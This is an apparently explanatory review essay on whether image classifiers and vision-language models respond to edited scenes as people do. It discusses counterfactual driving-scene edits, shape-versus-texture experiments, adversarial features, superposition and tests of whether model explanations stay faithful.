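The Claude models were given an instruction that explained the task and mentioned semantics, and their labels were English words that described the situation. DenseNet had to learn the difference between two unnamed classes from examples.

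The instruction could be considered part of the classifier, and for someone who uses Claude with it, the experiment directly tests whether concepts explain the labels. But the instruction also gave vision-language models more information about the task, which makes it harder to conclude that they flip earlier because of how they work. A fairer comparison would give Claude example pictures from classes "A" and "B" without explaining them, so that it also has to infer the rule. A simpler check would be to delete the sentence about semantics and see whether the labels flip at a different point.

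DenseNet's training labels raise a different doubt. Spanos and colleagues don't say where the labels came from, but if they follow *STEEX*, some "Move" pictures were probably taken while the driver was following another car in the lane. The annotators also worked from short clips, which show whether the car in front is moving. A classifier that receives a single frame would have to rely on indirect signs, such as brake lights or motion blur.

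So DenseNet may have learned a different rule from the one people applied in the survey. But its answer in the scene with the removed car is still wrong if the road is clear and nothing else requires a stop, because "Move forward" is then correct under both rules. The training labels might explain how DenseNet came to depend on something other than cars, in which case the fault would lie in the training data and not in convolutional networks. To test this, researchers could collect answers to the survey question for a few thousand photographs and train DenseNet on those.

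### How much can 31 people tell us?

Spanos and colleagues acknowledge that the survey was small but give no margins of error. DenseNet's share of visually correct pictures was 64.58% in the local order, which would match 31 out of 48 answers, and 56.67% in the local-global order, which would match 17 out of 30, though multiples of these numbers are also possible. With 48 answers, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the survey is too small to show which order produces better pictures for DenseNet.

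The difference in edits is more robust. Suppose each classifier was tested on 50 sequences, and its difference from people had a standard deviation of 3 edits across sequences. The standard error of each average would then be 3/√50 ≈ 0.42. DenseNet's average difference of 3.01 edits exceeds Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.86 by 2.15, or about 3.6 times the standard error of that comparison, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. The real margin of error is probably wider, because answers from the same person or about the same scene tend to be alike. Spanos and colleagues plan to recruit people from more disciplines and measure how much they disagree about the same picture.

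### Controls for the editor

Most of these doubts could be tested. To test whether the editor's traces matter, we could mask the car that blocks the lane and use the inpainting model to paint a car there. The new picture would have the usual traces but the same concepts. It would be even more useful to repaint a stretch of empty road as empty road in a "Move" scene. If that lowers DenseNet's score for "Move", the traces push the classifier towards "Stop", and they would have delayed its flips in the original experiment.

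Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, require something similar of their own editor, DiDAE. It describes a picture as a list of numbers computed by a large pretrained network, shifts that list along a direction that stands for one feature, and uses a diffusion model to turn the result back into a picture. If the list isn't shifted, the original picture should come back. One way of turning the list back into a picture loses fine detail even without an edit. Their default method stores the noise needed at each step and reproduces the original almost exactly, so the editing process itself introduces very little change.

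Another control is an irrelevant edit of the same size. If DenseNet flips in 30% of scenes when the editor removes the car in the lane, and in 28% when it repaints an equally large piece of a building, removing the car accounts for only 2 percentage points of the 30%. To test late flips, the program could make six irrelevant edits in a row and leave the car in place. If DenseNet still switches to "Move" around the sixth, the number of edits may matter more than what they change.

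A second editor would leave different traces, so a label change that occurs at the same step with both editors is less likely to depend on those traces. The choice of editor can change results considerably. Bender and colleagues decoded their edits in two ways and used the resulting pictures to retrain faulty classifiers. The method that stores the noise removed 11.4 percentage points more of the classifier's error than the other method on photographs of faces, but 9.4 points less on artificial pictures of squares.

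Researchers can also check each edit before trusting a label flip. Yang (2026) did this with single replaced objects in *Common Inpainted Objects In N Out of Context*. DiDAE runs the edited picture through the pretrained network again to see whether the intended feature moved in the right direction. In a test with fireboats and lifeboats, editing the water jet flipped the classifier's label 109 times, but 17 of those flips failed the check because the jet hadn't changed as intended.

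Passing this check doesn't prove that nothing else changed. For a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars on railways, 40 flips along a direction called "tracks" passed. Many of these edits rearranged the whole scene instead of adding rails, and often no car was left in the picture. Bender and colleagues also point out that when flips are tested on a separately trained copy of the classifier, a meaningless pattern would pass if it fools every classifier trained on the same pictures.

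### Continuing after the flip

To record early flips, the program should apply the whole edit set to every scene and keep all the pictures. People and classifiers would then label each picture separately, in random order, without knowing the original label. The difference could be negative as well as positive, and people could disagree with the original "Stop".

The full sequence would also show whether a flip lasts. Suppose DenseNet switches to "Move" at step 6, back to "Stop" at step 7 and to "Move" again at step 9. The current design would record step 6 as the flip, although we could learn little from that step about what DenseNet responds to. The extra edits would damage the pictures further, but every classifier could receive the same damaged pictures if they all used one edit set per scene.

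The examples should be drawn at random. Bender and colleagues show sixteen randomly drawn faces with every attempt by every method, including the failures. They say their evaluation still lacks a blinded study with people.

### A classifier with a planted feature

The most direct way to check the test is to run it on a classifier whose rule we already know, as Filandrianos and colleagues did with the grey cubes. Bender and colleagues did this with photographs, training a classifier on 1,406 pictures chosen so that every fireboat had a visible water jet and no lifeboat did. They then searched 6,144 features for those that flip the classifier's label. The water jet came first, although the search used no information about which feature they had planted. Retraining the classifier with the edited pictures raised its accuracy from 93.4% to 98.1% on boats without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3%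 on boats with one, as we would expect if the classifier had been relying on the jet.

The most useful control for the driving test would be a convolutional network that follows the human rule. Researchers could train one on scenes in which the label depends only on whether a car is in the lane, and everything else varies at random. If this network also changed its label three edits later than people did, the delay would come from the test.

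Another experiment by Bender and colleagues shows that a classifier can use a concept and still keep its label when that concept changes. They trained a convolutional network to label faces as blond or not blond. In 98% of the training pictures, the person's sex predicted the label, with men in the "not blond" class, so the network learned to use both hair colour and sex. They then used DiDAE to edit one or the other. The edits almost always worked as intended, for example darkening the hair without changing the rest of the face, but whether the label flipped was, in their words, "close to a coin toss".

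Their figures fit this description. They imply that about 71% of the photographs flipped in at least one of two attempts, which is close to the 75% chance of getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin.

The reason is that the two features now conflict. Let h be +1 for blond hair and −1 for other hair, and let w be +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. Suppose the network returns "blond" when

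s = a·h + b·w

is above zero. A blond woman has s = a + b. If the editor darkens her hair, s becomes b − a. If the network gives both features about the same weight, this is close to zero, and small details of the picture decide the label. Changing both features gives −a − b, which flips the label reliably. Someone who expected the hair edit alone to flip the label would wrongly conclude, about half the time, that the network ignores hair.

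The same thing could happen in the scene with the removed car. For example, a classifier might return "Stop" when its score is above zero. The score starts at −1.5, a car in the lane adds 2, a building ahead adds 1 and a pole adds 1, for a total of 2.5. Removing the car lowers the score to 0.5, so the label is still "Stop". Removing the pole then lowers it to −0.5, and the label changes. The change is then attributed to the pole, although the car had twice as much effect on the score.

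This imaginary classifier satisfies the semantic-level assumption, since its label depends only on concepts. It flips later than people because it also counts buildings and poles. A late flip by DenseNet could therefore mean either that it doesn't use human concepts or that it weights them differently than people do. The scores after each edit would help distinguish the two. If removing the car sharply lowers DenseNet's score for "Stop" and irrelevant edits of the same size don't, DenseNet is responding to the car or to something that disappeared with it. Spanos and colleagues already recorded the label probabilities after each edit, so they could start with their existing pictures.

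## Do other experiments show that image classifiers use different features from people?

In the edit test, the convolutional networks and the Swin transformer kept the old label for several more edits than people did, but traces left by the inpainting could explain part of the delay. Other experiments compare people and classifiers without inpainting. Most use photographs of single objects instead of traffic, and test which visual cues a network needs to recognise the object.

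### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A person or network that answers "cat" rather than "elephant" has gone by shape rather than texture.

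They showed these pictures to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. The noise leaves the brain little time to go back over the picture, and these networks can't go back over it either. All four networks had correctly classified the original cat and elephant skin, so they could recognise each cue on its own.

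Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet chose it 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Geirhos and colleagues report similar results for DenseNet-121, the design that Spanos and colleagues later tested on driving scenes. (Many of the pictures were hard for people and networks alike, and these percentages leave out every answer that matched neither cue.)

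The preference for texture depends heavily on the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. This network had the same design as before but chose the shape 81% of the time. It also performed better under almost every kind of distortion they tried, apart from blurring.

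A network can learn to classify many ordinary photographs without using outlines. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that uses only patches of 9 × 9 pixels and ignores how they fit together. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the right class was among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time. When they trained and tested it on the repainted pictures, this fell to 10.0%, compared with 79.0% for an unmodified ResNet-50 trained and tested the same way.

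### Removing one cue at a time

A network can follow texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still classify images correctly without texture. Suppose it gives 3 points to the class that the texture suggests and 2 points to the class that the shape suggests. A cat with elephant skin gets 3 points for "elephant" and 2 for "cat", so the network answers "elephant". If we remove the texture from an ordinary cat, "cat" still has 2 points and every other class has none, so the network answers "cat". Cue conflict experiments measure which cue has more influence, so measuring how much the network relies on one cue requires removing that cue.

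In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) took the second approach because they distrusted the hybrid pictures. The elephant skin contains colour and bits of contour as well as texture. Style transfer spreads it over the background as well as the cat, so there is more of it to detect. The icons that people clicked were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

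Their own experiment used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. The 20 participants chose from a list of words instead of icons. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up smaller parts. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the pictures to greyscale. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that each network and the group of people kept.

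| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT (a standard vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |

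The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy from the fine shuffle than from the smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape (the contours of small parts) and have no built-in bias towards texture.

The two treatments weren't equally strong, however. By the researchers' measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have reduced the network's accuracy more. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that they could reduce each cue but not eliminate it, and that shuffling adds block-like edges.

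Comparing the network with people is safer, because both saw the same altered pictures. When the pictures were smoothed, people lost 2.1% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20.5%. So this network depends on texture more than people do, although the paper's title denies a texture bias. The difference is even larger for local shape.

Part of the dispute is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, whereas someone else might call each bottle's contour a local shape. Both sets of results fit a network that relies on small-scale detail, whether that detail is called texture or local shape. The coarse shuffle hardly affected people, who can evidently recognise a dog from a few large pieces in the wrong order.

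The results also depend on the scoring rule. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if it gave the right category more than half of the total probability, while people simply picked a category. When they counted each network's top choice instead, ConvNeXtV2, a later version of ConvNeXt, rose from 64.7% to 74.8% on the fine shuffle, almost the same as people's 76.3%. The basic ResNet-50 rose only to 36.1%.

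Training also made a large difference. The two ResNet-50s in the table have the same design, but the one with modern training, which includes more varied pictures and a longer schedule, kept more than twice as much accuracy after the fine shuffle. It performed about as well as the ViT, so the difference between convolutional networks and transformers doesn't fully explain these results. The closest match to people was a transformer trained on pictures paired with text. Modern training didn't help every design, as EfficientNet's 24.0% shows.

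The features a network relies on also depend on its task. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, on medical images and on aerial photographs. The medical networks' performance generally fell most when colour was removed, which makes sense for tasks such as identifying stained tissue. The aerial networks relied on texture more than the other networks did, perhaps because fields and residential areas look like textures from above. We therefore can't assume that a DenseNet trained on driving scenes uses the same cues as one trained on ImageNet.

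### Useful patterns that people can't see

Shape, texture and colour are at least things that people can see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers also use patterns that people don't notice at all. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

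average of [ y · f(x) ] > 0,

that is, if it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robust if it stays useful even after an attacker has made the worst possible small change δ to every picture:

average of [ smallest value of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. It helps with ordinary pictures, but an attacker can turn it against the classifier.

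A pattern can predict the label well and still be too faint to see. For example, in pictures of 10,000 pixels, each pixel might be on average 0.02 units brighter than neutral in one class and 0.02 units darker in the other. If the pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, no single pixel predicts the class well. But the sum of all the pixels averages +200 in one class and −200 in the other, with a standard deviation of only √10,000 = 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time. Darkening every pixel by 0.04, which nobody would notice, moves a typical sum from +200 to −200.

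Ilyas and colleagues looked for such features in real photographs. They started with a classifier trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They changed each picture very slightly until the classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the picture with that class. A picture that still looked like a cat might now be labelled "deer". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

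In one version, the researchers chose the new label at random, so what people see in the picture carried almost no information about the label. In the other, every class had a fixed replacement, for example "deer" for every cat. A network that learned this rule from the visible cats would wrongly call every cat in the test a deer. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures, including results for a simplified version of ImageNet.

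| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with fixed replacements | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new network had learned something about real deer from pictures that looked like cats. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

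This is strong evidence that ordinary photographs contain predictive patterns that people overlook, and that networks can learn them. It also shows that the original classifier responds to such patterns, because they changed its label. It is harder to say how much the classifier depends on them in an unaltered photograph, where the visible cues agree with them.

The result makes a late flip in the edit test less surprising. A driving classifier might use faint patterns spread over the road and buildings, and removing one car would leave most of them in place. Nobody has run the relabelling experiment on the driving photographs, so this is only a possibility.

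### What are these patterns?

Later work has questioned how real and how common these features are. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran had made adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful. Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of a particular trained network.

To tell the two apart, they trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. They measured how much an adversarial change moved the average output of these four, and divided that by the typical difference in average output between real pictures of the two classes. A value near 1 means the other networks respond as if the picture had really changed class, and a value near 0 means they barely respond.

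When the attacker could alter each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range, 64.3% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1. When the limit was 8/255, only 0.2% did. So the smallest adversarial changes often exploit a quirk of one network, while larger ones mostly use patterns that other networks have learned too.

Crawford and colleagues then repeated the relabelling experiment with attacks designed not to affect the other networks. Accuracy fell to 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with fixed replacements, both close to chance. After a random flip, crop, rotation or colour change, about 86% of the pictures altered by these attacks went back to their original label, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial pictures kept their new one.

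The edit test could also compare networks with different starting weights, as Bender and colleagues did with their copy. If several DenseNets switched to "Move" at different steps, we would learn more about each network's quirks than about the scene.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that non-robust features predict labels, but doubt that these features carry much information about what is in a picture. They made training pictures with only robust or only non-robust features and used them to train networks in several ways, some without labels. They then tested how well a simple classifier could sort pictures using what each network had learned.

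On a set of small ImageNet pictures, non-robust features gave 64.5% of the usual accuracy when the network learned from labels, and 14.1% when a diffusion model learned from the same pictures without labels. Robust features gave 88.0% with labels and 86.1% without. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that work for one kind of training. DenseNet and the other conventional networks in the edit test learned from labels, which is where these shortcuts work, so this result gives no reason to think they avoid them.

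However, many of these patterns may belong to things that people recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that a non-robust feature may respond to a small but informative piece of a meaningful pattern, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker can change that piece without changing which animal the image shows. If this is right, a classifier could respond to part of a human concept and still be easy to fool.

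*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Suppose 100 features each overlap a little with the "car" feature, so that raising any one of them by 1 raises "car" by 0.1. Raising all 100 by just 0.1 then raises "car" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, although no car has been added to the image.

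Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition in small artificial networks changed how easy the networks were to fool. They also found that adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training pictures, changed the amount of superposition, both in these networks and in ResNet18. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects their account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. On artificial data with known features, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the non-robust ones, so it had fewer features to represent.

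Superposition would make a late flip harder to interpret. A network could have a good feature for cars and still change its label because many small, unrelated changes added up.

Non-robust features are also hard to remove by cleaning up the data. Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues tested such a classifier with a demanding attack of size 8/255, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They conclude that the non-robust features had come back, because the features a network learns depend on how it processes the pictures as well as on what the pictures contain.

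### How people correct a picture

The experiments described so far compare how people and networks label altered pictures, whereas *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* compares the alterations that people and algorithms make. The researchers took 50 handwritten digits that a convolutional network had misread and asked 42 people to edit each one so that the network would label it correctly. Five people did the same with 30 misclassified drawings of objects. Four algorithms produced counterfactuals for the same pictures.

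People made much larger edits than three of the algorithms did. The exception was Revise, which redraws the whole picture with a generative model. It changed the digits more than people did by one measure of distance and about as much by another. It failed altogether on many of the drawings.

The researchers asked half of the people who edited digits to make the smallest possible changes. These people made smaller edits than the others, but still larger edits than the three algorithms made. The researchers averaged everyone's version of a picture before measuring its distance from the original. Averaging can only make the edits look smaller than they typically were, so it can't explain why people's edits were larger than the algorithms'.

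People and algorithms also made different kinds of edits. People completed the 5 or drew the missing part of a pizza, and they added lines more often than they erased them. Most of the algorithms changed a few scattered pixels. The researchers conclude that people look for small changes, but judge their size by meaningful parts rather than pixels. This supports using semantic edits in explanations if the goal is to seem natural to people. It doesn't show whether the parts people drew were the ones the network had been missing.

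The network did respond to them, however. The researchers ran it many times on each edited picture, switching off random units each time, to see how certain it was. On the digits, its average confidence was 0.94 for people's versions, between 0.59 and 0.66 for three of the algorithms, and 0.33 for Revise. On the drawings, it was 0.71 for people's versions and at most 0.34 for any algorithm. (People didn't win on every measure. In a test for unusual pictures, for instance, Revise did better.)

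So a convolutional network can respond strongly to changes that make sense to people, but it can also change its label because of a few pixels that mean nothing to them. People's larger edits also changed more pixels, so we can't be sure that the network responded to a rotor blade itself. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that convolutional networks ignore everything people consider important.

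### Similar judgements can hide different reasons

Researchers also compare which pictures people and networks treat as similar. In a common version of the task, people pick the odd one out of three pictures. The network represents each picture as a list of numbers in one of its layers, and its choice is the picture whose list is furthest from the other two. A 2023 study by Lukas Muttenthaler and others, cited by Burgert and colleagues, found that a network's agreement with people depends more on how it was trained than on its size.

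Agreement on this task doesn't tell us which features determine a label. Suppose a network represents each road scene with two numbers, one for how much of the lane is blocked and one for some faint pattern:

| Scene | Blocked lane | Faint pattern | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car close ahead | 10 | 0 | Move |
| Car slightly further ahead | 9 | 1 | Stop |
| Empty road | 0 | 0 | Move |

The two scenes with cars lie close together, so the network picks the empty road as the odd one out, as people would. But its last layer returns "Stop" whenever the faint pattern exceeds 0.5, regardless of whether the lane is blocked. The similarity test depends mostly on the largest differences in the representation, while the last layer can rely entirely on a small one.

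The digit experiment found a mismatch of this kind. It counted two pictures as similar if training the network on either one would change it in much the same way. By this measure, people's edited digits were closer to typical examples of the right class than any algorithm's were. The measure therefore matched people's judgment of which pictures were good examples, yet barely visible changes were still enough to alter the network's label.

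### How well does this match the edit test?

The cue experiments support Spanos and colleagues' claim that many conventional networks don't respond to pictures as people do. They also support grouping vision transformers with convolutional networks, since a ViT lost about as much accuracy as a well-trained ResNet-50 in each condition.

They don't agree on which networks are most like people. Three designs appear in both the edit test and the experiment by Burgert and colleagues:

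| Design | Accuracy kept after the 6 × 6 shuffle | Edits after people's flip |
|---|---|---|
| Swin | 71.3% | 4.06 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.6% | 5.08 |
| EfficientNet | 24.0% | 3.30 |

People kept 76.3% after the shuffle, so EfficientNet is by far the least like them in the second column and the most like them in the third. Three networks are too few to establish a pattern, and the versions in the two experiments were trained on different data. Still, a design's similarity to people seems to depend on how it is measured.

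A preference for texture wouldn't by itself explain why DenseNet still predicted "Stop" after the car was deleted. Deleting a car removes its outline, texture and colour, so a classifier that detected cars only by their paint should still change its label, unless the paint of other cars was enough to keep it.

The driving task also depends on where objects are, which none of these experiments tested. Position hardly matters for the single objects in ImageNet, so a network can match people closely on ImageNet and still treat every car on a street alike, regardless of its position.

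Researchers could apply the same treatments to the driving photographs, but they would have to ask people for new labels. Shuffling the squares might move a car out of the lane, which could make "Move" the right answer, and turning the picture grey would hide the colour of a traffic light. Smoothing would leave the reasons for stopping mostly intact, without painting anything into the scene. If smoothing changed DenseNet's labels much more often than people's, that would be evidence that DenseNet uses fine surface detail to decide when to stop.

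## Do vision-language models respond to the same things as people?

In the driving test, the Claude models changed their label only one or two edits after people did. Spanos and colleagues concluded that vision-language models understand the semantics of a scene much as people do. But they had tested people on only one task, with just two labels, and their editor often left visible flaws. Later studies used better editors, larger groups of people and newer models, and most found clear differences between models and people.

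### Which object matters most in a scene?

In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) removed objects from photographs and measured how much each removal changed people's and models' descriptions of the scene. They started with 307 photographs and used Nano Banana 2, a recent Google image model, to make 1,306 edited versions, each with one object missing. Two people checked each removal. If either said the object was still there, the researchers looked at the picture again and discarded it if the removal had failed.

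They then gave 227 people and 19 models the same instruction, to guess in one sentence what might be happening and to leave out objects that don't help explain the scene. About ten people described each picture. Nobody saw two versions of the same scene or knew that some pictures were edited.

To compare descriptions, a program turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower the more they differ. Each model described the original five times and the edited version five times, which gives 25 pairs of sentences. The importance of the removed object o, which Wen and colleagues call its Counterfactual Semantic Saliency, is

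CSS(o) = 1 − average similarity of the 25 pairs.

Suppose a photograph shows a man on a bench with a dog and a newspaper. If the average similarity is 0.70 after removing the dog and 0.90 after removing the newspaper, the scores are 0.30 and 0.10, so the dog matters more. Removing even a trivial object gives a score above zero, because repeated descriptions of the same picture vary. The ranking of objects within a scene is therefore more informative than any single score.

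The models and people had the same top-ranked object in 57% to 65% of scenes. When the researchers split the people into two groups, the groups had the same top-ranked object in 73% of scenes. Guessing would match in about 25%, given how many objects the researchers removed from each scene, so the models' agreement with people was much closer to people's agreement with each other than to chance. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.58 between the two groups of people and 0.37 to 0.51 between models and people.

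The human figures may be slightly too high because Wen and colleagues seem to have compared both groups' descriptions of the edited pictures with the same ten descriptions of the original. An odd sentence among those ten would have shifted both groups' rankings in the same way, but not the models' rankings, which used each model's own descriptions.

The size of the gap also depends on how clear the human answer is. The table divides the scenes into quarters by how consistently individual people's descriptions pointed to the same object.

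| Agreement among individuals | Models match people | Two groups of people match |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 34% | 29% |
| Second quarter | 51% | 65% |
| Third quarter | 74% | 99% |
| Highest quarter | 92% | 100% |

The 99% and 100% figures are partly circular, because the researchers sorted the scenes by agreement among the same people. The models' 92% doesn't have this problem. When people clearly agreed on what mattered most, the models usually identified it too.

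This study also controls for the image editor's effects better than the driving test did. Wen and colleagues repeated all 1,306 removals with a different kind of model, the inpainting network MAT, and the gap remained. They also measured how much Nano Banana 2 changed the rest of each picture. These side effects were only weakly related to the removed object's size and affected models' descriptions about as much as people's.

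### Size, position and people

Wen and colleagues next looked at what kinds of objects had high scores. The models' descriptions depended more than people's did on objects that were large, near the centre or high in contrast, and less on whether a removed object was a person. The models may have gone on mentioning people who were no longer in the picture, or they may have mentioned people less often in the first place. The study doesn't separate these two explanations.

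Wen and colleagues compared the 19 models to find out which of these differences explains the gap. Models that gave more excess weight to size matched people's top object less often, with a correlation of −0.61 (p = 0.02). The correlations for contrast, position and people were −0.37, −0.23 and −0.15, and none was statistically significant. They therefore call size the dominant factor.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. With four attributes to test, a cautious significance threshold would be 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and the result for size does not meet it. The comparison also explains only why some models did worse than others. If all 19 models gave too little weight to people by the same amount, they could all lose many matches as a result, yet there would be no correlation.

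A model can also differ from people without making a mistake. In one scene, a fishing rod mattered most to people. Without it, they mistook the fishing equipment for a pile of rubbish. None of the 19 models ranked the rod first, and a large white bird had more effect on their descriptions. Models could often infer what was happening from other clues, but some wrongly described removed objects as if they were still there. Both kinds of answer give the rod a low score.

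The 19 models include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are about a year newer than the newest model in the driving test. The gap is therefore not just a weakness of early vision-language models.

### Editing the evidence that a model cites

Unlike DenseNet, a vision-language model can give reasons for its answer, and researchers can test those reasons by editing the picture. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) ask a model a question about a picture, then ask it to explain its answer. A language model picks out up to two visual details cited in the explanation. An image editor changes these details one after the other, and the researchers repeat the question after each edit.

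In one example, a model identified the sport in a picture as rugby and gave the oval ball as its reason. The editor was told to replace the ball with a round football. The model still answered "rugby" and gave the same reason.

A wrong answer counts against the model only if the edit worked, so the program checks each edit automatically. It masks the object that should change, aligns the two pictures and marks every pixel where the colour or local structure differs noticeably. If r_in is the share of marked pixels inside the mask and r_out the share outside it, the edit passes when

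r_in > 10% and r_out < 30%.

If an edit fails, the program tries once more and then drops it. The second condition is loose. If an object fills a tenth of the picture, the editor can alter almost 30% of the rest, an area nearly three times the size of the object, and still pass. The check also measures where the picture changed, but not what it changed into. Even so, when two annotators judged 128 edits, the check matched one of them on 90% of the edits and the other on 95%. The annotators matched each other on 87%.

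Each edit then gets two marks, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the new answer fits the edited picture, and the second is 1 if the new explanation cites only things that are still true of the picture. The score is the product of the two marks, averaged over the edits.

A model's answer doesn't have to change when an edit removes a feature cited in its explanation. Ding and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. If the editor removes the headlights, "car" is still correct, because the other parts are enough to identify it. The model fails only if its explanation still cites the headlights. Similarly, if a scene has both a car blocking the lane and a red light, a good classifier should still answer "Stop" after the car is removed. A test that only counts edits until the label flips can't distinguish a model whose explanation changes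 correctly from one whose explanation still cites the removed feature.

The table shows the average scores for all 300 questions and for the 80 about driving scenes.

| Model | All questions | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.44 | 0.55 |

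Even the best models failed about a third of the driving edits, which included turning a red light green and replacing a car at a junction with a bicycle. The order of the models is less certain, because the margins of error for driving are more than 0.1 either way. Gemini's overall score fell from 0.60 to 0.54 when GPT-5.2 was used to pick out the details and mark the answers, but changing the image editor made almost no difference.

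Answers were right more often than explanations. After the first edit, 71% of Gemini's answers fitted the new picture, but only 61% of its explanations did. So in some cases a model changed its answer correctly but still cited a detail that was no longer in the picture.

The language model that marks the answers is given the editing instructions but not the pictures, so its marks can be wrong if the editor didn't follow the instructions. Ding and colleagues checked its marks against two people's judgements on 100 valid edits. The two people agreed on 88, and the automatic score matched them on 83 of those 88.

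However, these people only marked the test, and no person took it. We therefore don't know how far a score of 0.60 is from human performance, although few people would call a round ball oval. Ding and colleagues also point out that passing the test shows only that their edits revealed no inconsistency. It doesn't prove that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and none is a Claude model.

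### Familiar objects with unusual details

The largest differences between models and people appear when a familiar object has something wrong with it. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, gave mammals a fifth leg, birds a third leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked models to count the legs or stripes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came close to people in the driving test, didn't give the right number of legs for any of the 91 altered animals.

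The other models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five gave the right answer every time on unaltered pictures. The altered pictures also included flags, board games and optical illusions. On these, the models averaged 17% accuracy, and about 76% of their answers were the ones that would normally be right. Some of the pictures were hard for people too, and people with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%.

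In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) used easier pictures and newer models. They made 554 pairs of images, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears, and asked 25 people a multiple-choice question about each. The majority answer was correct for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. A typical person would score somewhat lower, because the majority can be right even when some people answer incorrectly. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

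*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on a wider range of changes, including missing parts and altered medical scans. Its main questions reminded the model of what is usually true before asking what the picture showed, which made the test harder.

| Test | Models | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Average of five models from 2025 | 100% | 17.1% |
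| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% |
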